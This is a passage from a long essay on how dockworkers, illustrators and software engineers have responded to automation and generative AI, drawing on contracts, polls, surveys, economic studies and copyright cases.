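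The contract requires at least one operator for each new stacking crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Cranes already in use keep their old staffing, although Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the contract text was public, reported that the employers had promised an extra job per crane at existing sites too. The same article reported that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

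Dockworkers have stronger enforcement powers than writers. They can ask for an outside audit of any new technology, and a terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. If the terminal refuses to admit the violation, they may stop work there. Article 72 has nothing similar, although the Guild can take a studio to arbitration, as with any other breach.

The contract lets employers expand semi-automated machinery in exchange for guaranteed jobs tied to that machinery, according to FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike*. The union president, Harold Daggett, exaggerated when he told his members that it gave them full protection against automation. Members approved the contract in February 2025 with nearly 99 per cent in favour, according to ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's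 Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), and it runs until September 2030.

An older part of the contract instead pays dockworkers for the use of shipping containers, which eliminated most of the work of loading loose cargo by hand. Since 1960, employers have paid a "container royalty" on each ton of containerised cargo that union members do not pack or unpack. Part of the money goes to dockworkers as extra wages and part to their health plan. Employers had been keeping half the royalties above a certain tonnage, and the new deal returns that share to the workers. Unlike the croppers, dockworkers have received income from the machine, although those who left the docks for lack of work do not get a share.

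### Polls, politicians and the press

In a Gallup poll of about 1,000 American adults in August 2023, 72 per cent sympathised more with the writers than with the studios. The question did not mention AI, so we can't tell how many of these people cared about it and how many simply preferred writers to large companies.

Gallup has no matching figure for dockworkers, because it asks its questions about unions every August and the dock strike lasted only three days in October 2024. But its 2023 poll also asked about car workers, who were in a dispute with Detroit's manufacturers and would strike the following month. Of those polled, 75 per cent sympathised with the car workers. Given the size of the sample, that is hardly different from the writers' figure, and it counts against the idea that Americans automatically prefer people who work with their heads. Automation was a smaller issue for the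 car workers, though, so the poll cannot show that the public would have felt the same about a strike against robots.

Politicians were, if anything, more willing to help the dockworkers than the writers. In May 2023 President Biden said he hoped the writers would get the fair deal they deserved, which required no action from him. During the dock strike, business groups demanded that he use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to order strikers back to work for 80 days. He refused, five weeks before a presidential election. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, took the other side and sent the National Guard to his state's ports.

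Donald Trump made the strongest statement against automation in either dispute. After meeting Daggett in December 2024, the president-elect wrote that the money saved by automating ports was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes" to American workers. His objection to replacing dockworkers applies however good the cranes are, and no leading politician said anything so sweeping on behalf of screenwriters. Daggett called Trump a hero and gave him full credit for the deal. Trump also had votes to gain, and Labor Notes described the meeting as part of Republican efforts to win over union leaders.

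Commentators were harder on the dockworkers than on the screenwriters. According to EconoTimes' *2024 U.S. Port Strike Put Automation Ban Alongside Wage Talks*, the economics writer Noah Smith criticised the union on the second day of the strike for seeking to bar automated systems from its ports when its pay demands were close to being met. He also warned of wider damage to the economy. Labor Notes, which supports unions, defended the strikers but complained that their leaders had held secret meetings and kept members uninformed.

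In the Los Angeles Times, by contrast, Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, described the writers' strike as the first workplace battle between humans and AI and said the humans had won. These examples suggest a difference in tone, but only a count of editorials could show which group the press more often called Luddites, or whether it meant the word as an insult.

The Luddite comparison fits the dockworkers' opening demand fairly well, since they wanted to keep the machines out, as the croppers did. But the writers also opened by demanding a ban. Both unions then settled for rules about pay and staffing, so it is misleading to describe the writers as reasonable bargainers and the dockworkers as enemies of progress.

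### Other explanations

If educated commentators were kinder to the screenwriters than to the dockworkers, that would look like the double standard that displaced factory workers complain about, but other differences between the two strikes could explain the kinder treatment.

The dockworkers' demand for a 62 per cent raise sounds less greedy beside the writers' settlement of about 13 per cent over three years once their wages are compared. At $39 an hour, a dockworker on the top rate earned about $81,000 for a full year without overtime. By the studios' own figures, a junior staff writer earned $91,000 to $109,000 for 20 to 24 weeks at the minimum rate. She might have had no work for the rest of the year, and many dockworkers earned far more than $81,000 through overtime. Still, anyone who thought the dockworkers too well paid to deserve sympathy should have had the same doubt about many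 of the writers.

Economic disruption is a better explanation. The dock strike hit about three dozen ports, pushed up shipping prices and left cargo waiting, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). JPMorgan analysts estimated the strike could cost the economy up to $4.5 billion a day. The Milken Institute, a California research group, put the damage from the Hollywood strikes at about $5 billion over several months. The dock strike also began days after Hurricane Helene had devastated parts of the Southeast. Most viewers noticed the writers' strike when their late-night shows went off the air. Camera crews, drivers and make-up artists lost months of work, but critics rarely held this against the writers.

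The leaders' conduct mattered too. Daggett had earned more than $900,000 from two union posts in 2023, and he warned before the strike that he would "cripple" the country. The Hollywood employers embarrassed themselves when an unnamed executive told the trade publication Deadline that the plan was to let the strike drag on until writers began losing their homes. People who disliked Daggett or that executive may have taken a side without thinking about automation.

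Fame probably mattered less. Film stars joined the writers' picket lines, and in July 2023 the actors went on strike themselves. But in the Gallup poll 67 per cent sympathised with the actors, fewer than sympathised with the car workers, who had no celebrities among them. Famous supporters attract press coverage, but there is little sign here that they win over the public.

Much of the work the dockworkers were defending was already mental, although the usual argument is that AI threatens a writer's judgement while a crane only replaces muscle. A crane operator uses fine judgement to land a heavy steel box on a moving ship. The dockworkers' union also represents the clerks who plan where each container will go on board, and the contract reserves this work for them even when they do it on a computer.

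US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a studio that replaced its writers entirely would have scripts that anyone could copy. This gave the studios their own reason to keep human writers. Port employers lose no such rights when they automate container handling. The writers also benefited from timing, because AI was poor at writing screenplays in 2023. The studios were giving up savings they could not yet make, whereas port employers were giving up machines that already worked in Rotterdam and Los Angeles.

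The two strikes differed in too many ways to show how much of the response was due to the kind of work. They do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that mental workers who resist machines get sympathy and manual workers get contempt, because the dockworkers had a US president who refused to order them back to work and a president-elect who agreed with them about automation. To test whether the type of work matters by itself, a researcher would have to describe the same dispute to different people and change only the occupation.

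### What bargaining costs other people

The case for settling automation by contract is that workers help decide the terms and share the gains. A contract can also be more flexible than a law. The writers' 2023 contract lasted under three years, so both sides could revisit AI before the technology had changed much, although their new contract runs for four. In June 2026 the actors approved a contract with protections against synthetic performers, and a strike was never likely, according to Dalton (2026), *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

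The case against the dockworkers' staffing rules is that other people pay for them and have no say in them. Fortune (2025) reported that port operators say American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. If the operators are right, everyone who buys imported goods pays for the rules. The size of that cost is uncertain. A 2021 report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation can still cut an employer's wage bill without moving containers any faster. It also makes strikes less effective, which is part of its appeal to employers, according to Labor Notes.

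A contract also protects only the people it covers. Its terms depend on how much damage the union can do by striking, and a few thousand dockworkers can do a great deal. Illustrators mostly lack a union, so they could not have struck for protections like those in the screenwriters' Article 72, however strong their case.

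## Illustrators and other visual artists since 2022

In 2022, several programs that turn written descriptions into pictures, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, became available to the public within a few months of each other. Their developers had trained them on enormous numbers of pictures copied from the web, mostly without asking the people who made the pictures. Illustrators, photographers and designers have mainly responded by suing, lobbying governments and refusing to use the programs, rather than by striking.

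### Commissions and pay

Economists looked first at freelance websites, which record every job that a client posts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two of their studies. Demirci and colleagues found a 17 per cent drop in postings for image work after the generators came out, and Hui and colleagues found significant falls in artists' employment and earnings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit declines in both graphic design and 3D modelling. But Jing Liu and colleagues, in a 2023 study of the site Upwork, found fewer jobs for writers and programmers and no such effect on image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports this conflict and suggests that Liu and colleagues found no effect because the image tools of the time could do only a narrow range of jobs.

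Experience gave freelancers little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI did no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. In the American payroll records, by contrast, the fall in employment was among beginners. Freelancers have to win each job separately, which may be why a fall in hiring affects experienced ones as quickly as beginners.

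The most detailed evidence on illustrators comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post drawings in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI, a writing program, released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was only 4 per cent for new comics, because the program could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel.

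Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, therefore used comic artists as a comparison group. If people had been losing interest in Pixiv, both groups would have posted less. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists', and by 14.3 per cent among illustrators who linked to pages where they made money, such as paid subscription pages.

Illustrations were getting fewer bookmarks from viewers, and uploads fell furthest among artists whose usual subject, such as Pokémon, had attracted the most AI pictures. Competition from AI explains this pattern better than protest does, though some illustrators may have stopped posting to keep their pictures out of training data.

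Buyers, meanwhile, did well. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 it began to accept AI images on some subjects but not on others, where brand names raised legal worries. Goldberg and Lam compared the two groups. On the subjects open to AI, total sales rose by 39 per cent and the number of active artists by 88 per cent, while about 23 per cent of the artists who did not use AI left. Average sales per artist therefore fell by about a quarter (1.39 divided by 1.88 is 0.74). Artists could not make up for this by raising their prices, because the marketplace charges the same for every image.

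Artists' organisations report heavier losses, but their samples are weak because people who have lost work have more reason than others to respond. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, which represents British writers and illustrators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. It received nearly 800 responses, according to the arts website Theatre Full Stop. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that 26 per cent of the illustrators who replied said they had lost commissions to AI, and 37 per cent said it had reduced their earnings.

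About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered its latest survey, and 58 per cent of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI (PetaPixel, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, 2026). The association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), says that income is "down by 142%", which is impossible, and PetaPixel reports that respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent. The 142 per cent seems to be the increase in members' reported losses. Those losses totalled about £1 million, with an average of £34,900, which implies that the average is based on only about 29 photographers.

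A much larger online survey by the Freelance League of Japan, with 24,991 responses, produced a lower figure. About one in ten of the creative workers who replied had lost income to AI, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. In a 2026 poll of 403 illustrators by the magazine Creative Boom, around 60 per cent said AI had affected their work or income, but the magazine said it could not separate AI's effect from that of a slow year (*Illustrator pricing in 2026*, 2026).

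Many artists' incomes were already falling before 2022. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, found that the typical self-employed income of British visual artists fell by 47.5 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. Image generators were on sale for only the last year or so of that period and can't have caused much of the fall. Handloom weavers, too, had lost more than half their pay before power looms wove much of the cloth.

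Figures for whole occupations are less alarming. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, from the Association for Cultural Economics International, finds that artists mostly use AI for early drafts and ideas, and that the early labour-market data look more like a change in artists' tasks than immediate replacement. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job advertisements for creative professionals had risen over six months. However, Adobe sells AI tools, and freelance book illustrators seldom get work through job advertisements.

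### The survey of 378 professional artists

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) is the fullest account of how visual artists feel about generative AI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 378 people who had earned at least some income from visual art, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. About three-quarters made their living mainly from art.

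Others have since summed up the results as 99 per cent of artists disliking generative AI and 85 per cent refusing it. The first figure is right, and 92 per cent disliked it strongly. The second is the share who never use it in their work, and not all of them were refusing on principle. One illustrator tried the tools for still images and short animations and gave up because the results were unusable, so better software might win that person back. Another tried Midjourney and stopped on learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission, an objection that better software would not remove.

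Most of the artists who had used generative AI did not sound enthusiastic about it, and they had often used it because an employer or client pressed them to. One worker's former boss had said "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had reported that it did some things worse. Some clients supply AI-generated pictures and expect the artist to work from them. A third of respondents said that people now expected them to finish work faster. The screenwriters' contract forbids studios to require writers to use AI, but only 12 per cent of these artists belonged to a union or similar body.

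Roughly a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither or got mixed messages. Most of the encouragement came from companies with staff artists. Most of the discouragement came from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputation. A scientific illustrator said that art directors would "blacklist immediately" anyone caught using AI.

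Jiang and colleagues' recruitment method limits how far their percentages can be generalized. They recruited 35 people through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from posts that Harry Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, asked people in his network to share on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Instagram. These online recruits had to show a portfolio or similar proof that they were professionals, but this check did not balance opinions. Artists who quietly use Midjourney and fear being blacklisted had little reason to volunteer. The researchers acknowledge that a survey on AI's effect on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views, and they do not claim that their results represent all artists.

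Surveys that recruit people differently get very different results. In a survey reported in Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), the largest group of creative workers, 41 per cent, were open to AI but not fully convinced by it, and most of that group used it at least weekly. Neither Adobe's figure nor the 99 per cent is a good estimate of what illustrators in general think. The Pixiv data are more useful because they record what artists posted. Fewer than one in 200 established artists there took up AI, at least in the first months after the generator appeared.

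Artists in poorer countries may be less able to refuse to use AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used generative AI, and six of those ten said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI fifteen minutes at most.

### Refusal as resistance

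In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue that not using generative AI was a form of collective resistance for the artists they studied, rather than a private preference. In spring 2024 they interviewed 15 American artists who identified as queer, recruited through Reddit and Twitter. The advertisement asked for both positive and negative views of generative AI. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

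One illustrator said she deliberately avoids using AI because companies trained it without artists' consent. A fan-fiction writer felt she had betrayed other writers and artists by once asking ChatGPT to explain something technical. Another artist no longer posts work online and shows it only in person, so that no company can collect it.

Taylor and colleagues compare these artists to the Luddites, whom they describe as "workers who recognized that the future on offer was not meant for them". The comparison fits the artists' motive, since the interviewees objected to what companies were doing with AI more than to machines in general. One thought the early, glitchy AI pictures were better art than the polished ones. But only one of the 15 lived mainly from art. Most were refusing on behalf of people whose jobs were at risk, so they were more like the croppers' sympathetic neighbours than the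 croppers themselves.

Refusing to use image generators is also much less effective than the Luddites' frame-breaking, which stopped the broken frames from making stockings. Midjourney works just as well without one illustrator's subscription. Refusal works only when the people who commission and sell art join in, as some publishers and conventions have.

The nearest thing to frame-breaking is Nightshade, a program that alters pictures in ways people barely notice. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. Nightshade's sister program, Glaze, is purely defensive and hides an artist's style from image generators. Artists who use Nightshade are trying to damage someone else's machine, though only if its owner takes their pictures to train it. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how artists use such tools.

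This resistance also harms other artists. Strangers now count the fingers in drawings posted online to look for signs of AI, and they falsely accuse some of the people who post them. Several artists in both studies recorded themselves drawing, or knew of others who did, to prove that they had made the work themselves.

### The machine trained on its rivals' work

An image generator can draw only because its makers trained it on pictures that people had already made, mostly without asking or paying those people, and it then competes with them for commissions. The power loom was not built from weavers' work in this way. One argument holds that because artists have supplied the means of their own displacement, unpaid, the companies owe them a say and a share of the proceeds, in addition to whatever help society owes any displaced worker.

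Publishers Weekly reports that the children's illustrator Chris Haughton got Midjourney to produce a squirrel in his own style, and that the cover of one of his books appeared 88 times in a single training dataset. Photography reduced the demand for portrait painting, according to a Gallup article on AI and the arts, but cameras, like other earlier inventions, did not need to be trained on artists' work.

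The designers of the shearing frame had to know how croppers finished cloth, but no cropper received a royalty on the machine. Newton and Dhole (2023), in *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?*, point out that factories broke artisans' skills into separate steps and that businesses often stole methods from the people who had developed them, sometimes with governments' encouragement. Illustrators are therefore not the first workers whose knowledge was used to build a machine without payment.

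A company that trains on an illustrator's portfolio copies particular pictures that she made and that the law already treats as hers, whereas an engineer who studied the croppers copied a method that belonged to no one in particular. Haughton has suffered an injury that no cropper did, because customers never asked for cloth finished in one man's style.

But much of what the finished program offers customers is, again, method. In a lawsuit over car photographs, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt argue that their outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If they are right, a generator takes from most artists roughly what the shearing frame took from croppers, and the extra wrong is copying the files in the process.

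Defenders of AI also say that human artists learn by studying other people's pictures without paying for them. One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees answered by citing fan art, where artists may freely use a "base", a template published for others to draw over, but may not trace a picture without its maker's consent. By that standard, whether a use is fair depends on what the artist could reasonably expect when she posted the work. An artist who put drawings online in 2013 expected other people to learn from them but could hardly have expected a company to use them to build a system that competes with her.

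The evidence suggests that payment would not settle many artists' complaints about AI training. In the photographers' survey, 98.4 per cent wanted compensation for past use of their pictures, but 89.9 per cent were not interested in licensing them for AI training. Even so, their association was asking AI companies for licensing deals in a joint statement with other visual artists' bodies. Writers seem more willing to license their work. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 81 per cent of 13,574 members of a British authors' royalty society would welcome a collective licence.

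Payment might also be very small. If a company set aside $100 million a year for the makers of a billion training images (both figures are invented), each image would earn ten cents a year, and an illustrator with 500 pictures in the dataset would receive $50. She would have no complaint about theft, but she would still have lost her commissions. A company that trained a model only on pictures it had bought, or on pictures too old for copyright, would owe her nothing under this argument, however many jobs it took from her. The argument from training data is therefore a good reason to pay artists, but it is not a complete argument against replacing them.

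### What the courts have decided

No American court has ruled on whether companies may train image generators on artists' work without permission. The first class action by artists, against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, began in January 2023. The judge has moved the hearing that could decide its main questions to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Disney and other studios are suing Midjourney separately, and in September 2026 a judge approved a protocol for Midjourney to hand its training data to the studios' lawyers.

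American rulings on training AI with books have been mixed. In June 2025 one federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Another judge ruled for Meta that month but suggested that authors could win by showing that AI works flood their market. That theory would help illustrators most, because buyers treat AI images as substitutes, as Goldberg and Lam found. The theory was still unsettled in September 2026, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*. Britain's High Court found that some of Stability AI's outputs infringed Getty Images' trademarks, but Getty had dropped its claim over training during the trial.

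Like the croppers, the artists have turned to old laws that were not written with the new machine in mind. The British government at first preferred to let AI companies use any work whose owner had not opted out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that, of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation online, 3 per cent supported this and 88 per cent wanted companies to buy licences in every case. Creators had the most reason to reply, so the result shows how strongly they feel but is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

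### The gatekeeping charge

The Luddites tried to keep women and untrained workers off the frames, and critics say illustrators are now doing much the same to people who cannot draw. They argue that the real barrier to making pictures was years of training, and that artists who completed it are defending their privilege. Newton and Dhole worry about job losses, but they write that image generators could let people who have lost limbs or have a neurological disorder make art. Peter Woodbridge, who runs a British studio that uses AI, says a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work with a surface quality close to what a full studio could produce in 2020.

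A charity that could never have paid an illustrator can now have a poster, and data from the stock-image marketplace support this claim about access. The marketplace gained about 940 active artists a month and lost about 230 who did not use AI. The variety of images grew by 28 to 35 per cent, and production and sales grew proportionally most in small, specialised subjects.

Illustration, however, was never a closed trade like framework knitting. Nobody needs an apprenticeship or a licence to sell a drawing, and £12,500 a year is a low income. Jiang and colleagues suggest that art may be more open than salaried work to disabled people and to those who face discrimination from employers. A quarter of their respondents were disabled, but because of how they were recruited, the proportion may be different in the profession as a whole. If commissions disappear, these artists will lose a way into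 paid work, even though more people will be able to make pictures.

Most artists' demands would not stop an amateur from making anything. Several of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed had few objections to private use of image generators and minded only when someone profited from it. Requiring developers to pay for training data wouldn't exclude amateurs either, though it could raise the price of the tools. Large companies such as Disney and Adobe own or can license huge collections of pictures, and smaller developers can't, so a rule meant to protect illustrators might leave a few big firms in control of the tools that replace them.

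The charge does fit some of the ways artists police one another. Many conventions ban AI pictures from the stalls where artists sell their work. These bans keep out people who churn out thousands of images, but they also keep out a disabled artist who uses a generator because her hands shake. Labelling would be fairer to her, and 96.1 per cent of the photographers in the association's survey wanted it made compulsory. But labelling would do little for illustrators' incomes, since customers of the stock marketplace bought AI images that were already labelled.

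## Software engineers, who automated other people's work

For decades, software engineers published code and answered one another's questions online, and AI companies used this material to train models to do the same work. Most software engineers use these models every day, whereas many illustrators refuse to use programs trained on their pictures.

### How much code AI writes

A coding agent takes an instruction in plain English, writes the program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. *Programming in 2026* (Montalenti, 2026) describes programmers who release whole working products in which the agent wrote 99.9 per cent of the code. Lerner writes in *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?* (2026) that in about a year of working with AI he has not defined any data structures, the plans for how a program arranges its information. He says he gets more done,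 with fewer bugs. Montalenti's company makes tools for programmers and Lerner sells courses to them, so neither is neutral.

Willison (2026) quoted a programmer who said that typing code had never been the hard part of the job, and that AI could not do the hard parts, such as designing a system. But choosing data structures is part of design, and Lerner has left that to AI.

Programming was easier to automate than most mental work because a computer can check much of the result. An agent can run its own code and see whether it fails, but nobody has an equivalent test for a legal brief.

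In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). In the 2026 survey, 80 per cent said they used AI for at least an hour a day. Programmers still do some work without it. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write familiar kinds of code and 61 per cent to find bugs, but only 20 per cent to run or repair systems that customers are using.

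Montalenti says that senior programmers have never been more capable, while Silicon Valley firms have cut back or frozen the hiring of juniors. This matches the payroll study of young workers in exposed jobs. He adds that university enrolment in computer science, which had more than tripled since 2006, is falling fast.

The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who work in an organisation of one rose from 3.9 to 10.5 per cent in a year. The company's chief executive thinks agents are letting people set up alone. That may be true of some, but the company also describes programmers who advertise for work for months, and some people who call themselves a business may be out of work.

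### Results and craft

The journalist Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 software developers for a New York Times Magazine article in March 2026. Simon Willison, whom Thompson also interviewed, reports in his blog post *Coding After Coders* (Willison, 2026) that most of them were optimistic. Some thought cheaper software might increase demand for it so much that more programmers would be needed. Others missed writing code by hand. An Apple engineer said that the work can be "fun and fulfilling and engaging" and that having the computer do it takes this away. He asked Thompson not to name him because Apple has embraced AI. Willison took this as a sign that an unknown number of other critics are keeping quiet, which makes the optimism of people who work for Google, Amazon and Microsoft somewhat weaker evidence of what developers there think.

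The technologist Anil Dash, one of the optimists, told Clive Thompson that AI takes the most soulful parts of artists' work and leaves them the drudgery, whereas in coding it takes the drudgery. In *Coders after AI*, Dash (2026) adds that programmers have shared code freely for half a century and that their tools have nearly always done some of the work for them. Both habits make it easier for programmers to forgive AI for copying.

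But programmers disagree about which part of their work is drudgery. The programmer Les Orchard described a split between people who love the craft and people who love the results. *Grief and the AI Split* (Tsai, 2026) presents this alongside a comment by the writer John Gruber, who thinks the important change is that people are using AI to make apps and services that nobody would have written otherwise. People who wanted those apps only gain from this.

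The best-known expression of grief over AI coding tools is Nolan Lawson's essay *We mourn our craft*, from early 2026. Lawson, a web developer, writes that he did not ask for "a robot to consume every blog post and piece of code" he ever wrote. He compares his new job to airport security, because he has to check AI-written code for anything dangerous. He thinks the worst thing about the tools is that they work. He tells programmers in their forties that junior colleagues will overtake anyone who avoids the tools, and that people with a mortgage and a family will give in. He writes, "I don't celebrate the new world, but I also don't resist it."

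Lawson's readers were sad about different things. One had twice contributed small changes to Pinafore, Lawson's former program for using social networks, and remembered Lawson correcting the code and giving credit for it. This reader could soon have AI build a private Pinafore, but if that had been possible earlier, the two would never have met. Another mourned the craft but worried more about their family's income. A 23-year-old who writes compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run, said no robot would replace the pleasure of the hobby.

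Hobbyists can go on coding by hand, as people still weave by hand, but Lawson is losing the chance to do it for a living. He may well keep his salary, in which case he has lost much less than a cropper did, though he has still lost something he cared about.

One reader called the idea that this is inevitable "industry propaganda" and said the cost of running the models and new laws were among the things that might stop it. Lawson agreed that regulation might be the only thing that could. Yet the same reader had hand-written only about 1% of the code he had committed in the previous six months.

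### The charge of complicity

In October 2026 Goedecke, himself a software engineer, argued that his colleagues are the last people who should complain about automation. Customers pay for software because it does tasks they would otherwise pay a person to do, and he names travel agencies, record shops, typesetting firms and trading-floor runners among the businesses and jobs it has mostly destroyed. Engineers made their living from this, so he considers those who now identify with the Luddites to be more like the smiths and mechanics who built the power looms. He writes "No crying in the casino" and concludes that it is undignified for engineers to turn against automation just as it reaches their own work.

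In June 2025, World of Weird Things' *Why and how A.I. became the programmer's worst best friend* had already mocked the press for relishing this irony, arguing that automated coders mostly failed. That reply no longer works, so a reply to Goedecke has to address the moral argument.

His claim about what software does is too broad, as he partly admits. He excepted games and social networks from the start, and he agreed when commenters pointed out that some programs do work no person could do. For example, the program that turns a brain scanner's readings into a picture did not take a clerk's job.

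Programmers have also spent seventy years automating their own work. Lerner describes how engineers once changed a computer's task by cutting wires and soldering parts, and how each later generation of programming languages took over work that the previous one had left to people. According to an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in January, programmers learn to write a script for any task they have done three times. They can fairly say that they never exempted their own work from automation. But automation had always benefited them. According to O'Reilly's *The end of programming as we know it*, the internet's ready-made services created a need for more programmers. This probably made it easy for them to believe that typists and travel agents would be fine too.

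Many engineers did profit, but they took only part of the gain. Suppose 100 companies each pay £20,000 a year for a payroll program and each dismiss two clerks who earned £25,000 (all these figures are invented). The clerks lose £5 million a year. The software firm receives £2 million, and its ten engineers earn £80,000 each, or £800,000 in total. Each engineer has done very well and has helped to put 200 clerks out of work. But 84 per cent of the clerks' lost wages has gone to the software firm's owners and other staff, to the 100 companies, and, if competition brings prices down, to the companies' customers. It was also the companies that decided to dismiss the clerks.

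The engineers knew what a payroll program was for, so they can't plead ignorance. Goedecke cites the engineer who built VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, and agonised about what it would do to bookkeepers.

Age matters more than how the money was divided. An engineer who joined a large technology company in 2005 has had twenty good years, but someone who graduated in 2025 may never have had a programming job. After publishing the essay, Goedecke added that anyone who has not personally profited is blameless. This is a large concession because it excuses beginners, whom firms have stopped hiring. It also excuses volunteers who gave their code away, although the essay counts every contribution to free software as another part in the machine of progress. The charge then falls mainly on established engineers, whom AI has so far hurt least.

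Nearly everyone has gained something from other people's displacement. Anybody who books a flight online saves money that used to pay a travel agent. If such gains took away a person's right to object to automation, no customer could object. The handloom weavers couldn't have objected either, because spinning machines had put the spinners out of work and given the weavers their best years. Goedecke can fairly answer that engineers, unlike customers, were paid to build the machines. When a commenter said that AI threatens many people who are not engineers, Goedecke replied that engineering managers had profited too. Investors and salespeople also profited, as did the companies that bought the software to employ fewer clerks.

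He also cites the engineers' lockout of 1852, which he says the men lost partly because people rightly saw them as hypocrites. But the sentence he quotes from The Times calls their complaint "merely the cry of the handloom weavers" against "inevitable and irresistible laws". The newspaper was arguing that resistance was useless, and it would have said the same to the weavers, who had not built the looms and so could not be accused of hypocrisy.

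Even hypocritical engineers have a right to fair treatment, as do copywriters who never spoke up for welders. An engineer who said that travel agents should have adapted can't consistently say that programming is too precious to automate, unless she admits she was wrong about the travel agents. That change of mind would be suspiciously well timed, and a fair test of it is whether she wants the same protection for call-centre workers as for herself.

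Goedecke writes that if engineers think it was wrong to destroy other people's jobs, it is "only fair" that they destroy their own. But travel agents whose jobs were lost to software gain nothing when an engineer loses hers. The savings go to her employer and to the company that sells the AI.

### Programming as art

One of the angry engineers Goedecke links to is Glyph Lefkowitz, a well-known programmer. In *Programming Isn't Special*, Lefkowitz (2026) asks why writers went on strike and artists signed open letters while so many programmers decided that AI was fine for their own field. He thinks they believe that code is merely functional and so cannot be art. He counters with an example from the critic John Berger, in which an art historian writes almost ecstatically about a group portrait that officials had commissioned from a poor old painter who needed the money. Lefkowitz says that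 most painting and writing is paid work for a dull purpose, and that copywriters use many of the same skills as novelists. He compares most code to copywriting and a little of it to poetry, and thinks people should not use AI to write either.

His own example is Deferred, a device he invented for programs that have to wait for something, such as a reply from another computer. Programmers used to attach two further instructions to every such request, one for success and one for failure, which worked but which he found ugly and tedious. Deferred replaced both with a single object, and other programmers developed the idea until a version of it became part of JavaScript, the main language of web pages. He says he would have had neither the skill nor the motivation to invent it if he hadn't gone through the tedium himself. If AI takes over the tedious work, perhaps nobody will be annoyed enough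 to find the next improvement.

Montalenti also calls programming a craft, but he doubts that this matters to anyone except programmers. People read fiction partly to share a human author's experience, he says, but nobody reads code for fun, and a program's users care only whether it works. Lefkowitz can reply that other programmers read code and build on what they admire. That is a good reason for some people to keep writing beautiful code, but it doesn't show that a payroll system needs it.

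Lefkowitz claims that programming is an art as ordinary as journalism, so Goedecke's ridicule of the idea that software engineering is "a priceless art" does not quite address his view. Nor does Lefkowitz rest his case on lost jobs. Goedecke later added that there are many other reasons to dislike AI and that his essay does not answer them. Still, his list of automation's victims includes typesetters, who are a problem for Lefkowitz. They arranged words on a page with great skill for mundane purposes, so by Lefkowitz's standard they were artists, and programs took their work. Anyone who defends programming as art would have to regret that too, to be consistent. Lefkowitz could reply that a person still chooses the layout when software sets the type, but the same reply applies to coding agents, since a person still tells them what to build.

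A year earlier Lefkowitz had been making a practical case. Lefkowitz (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, offered a formula for deciding whether AI saves time:

(W + I + C + E) ÷ (P × H)

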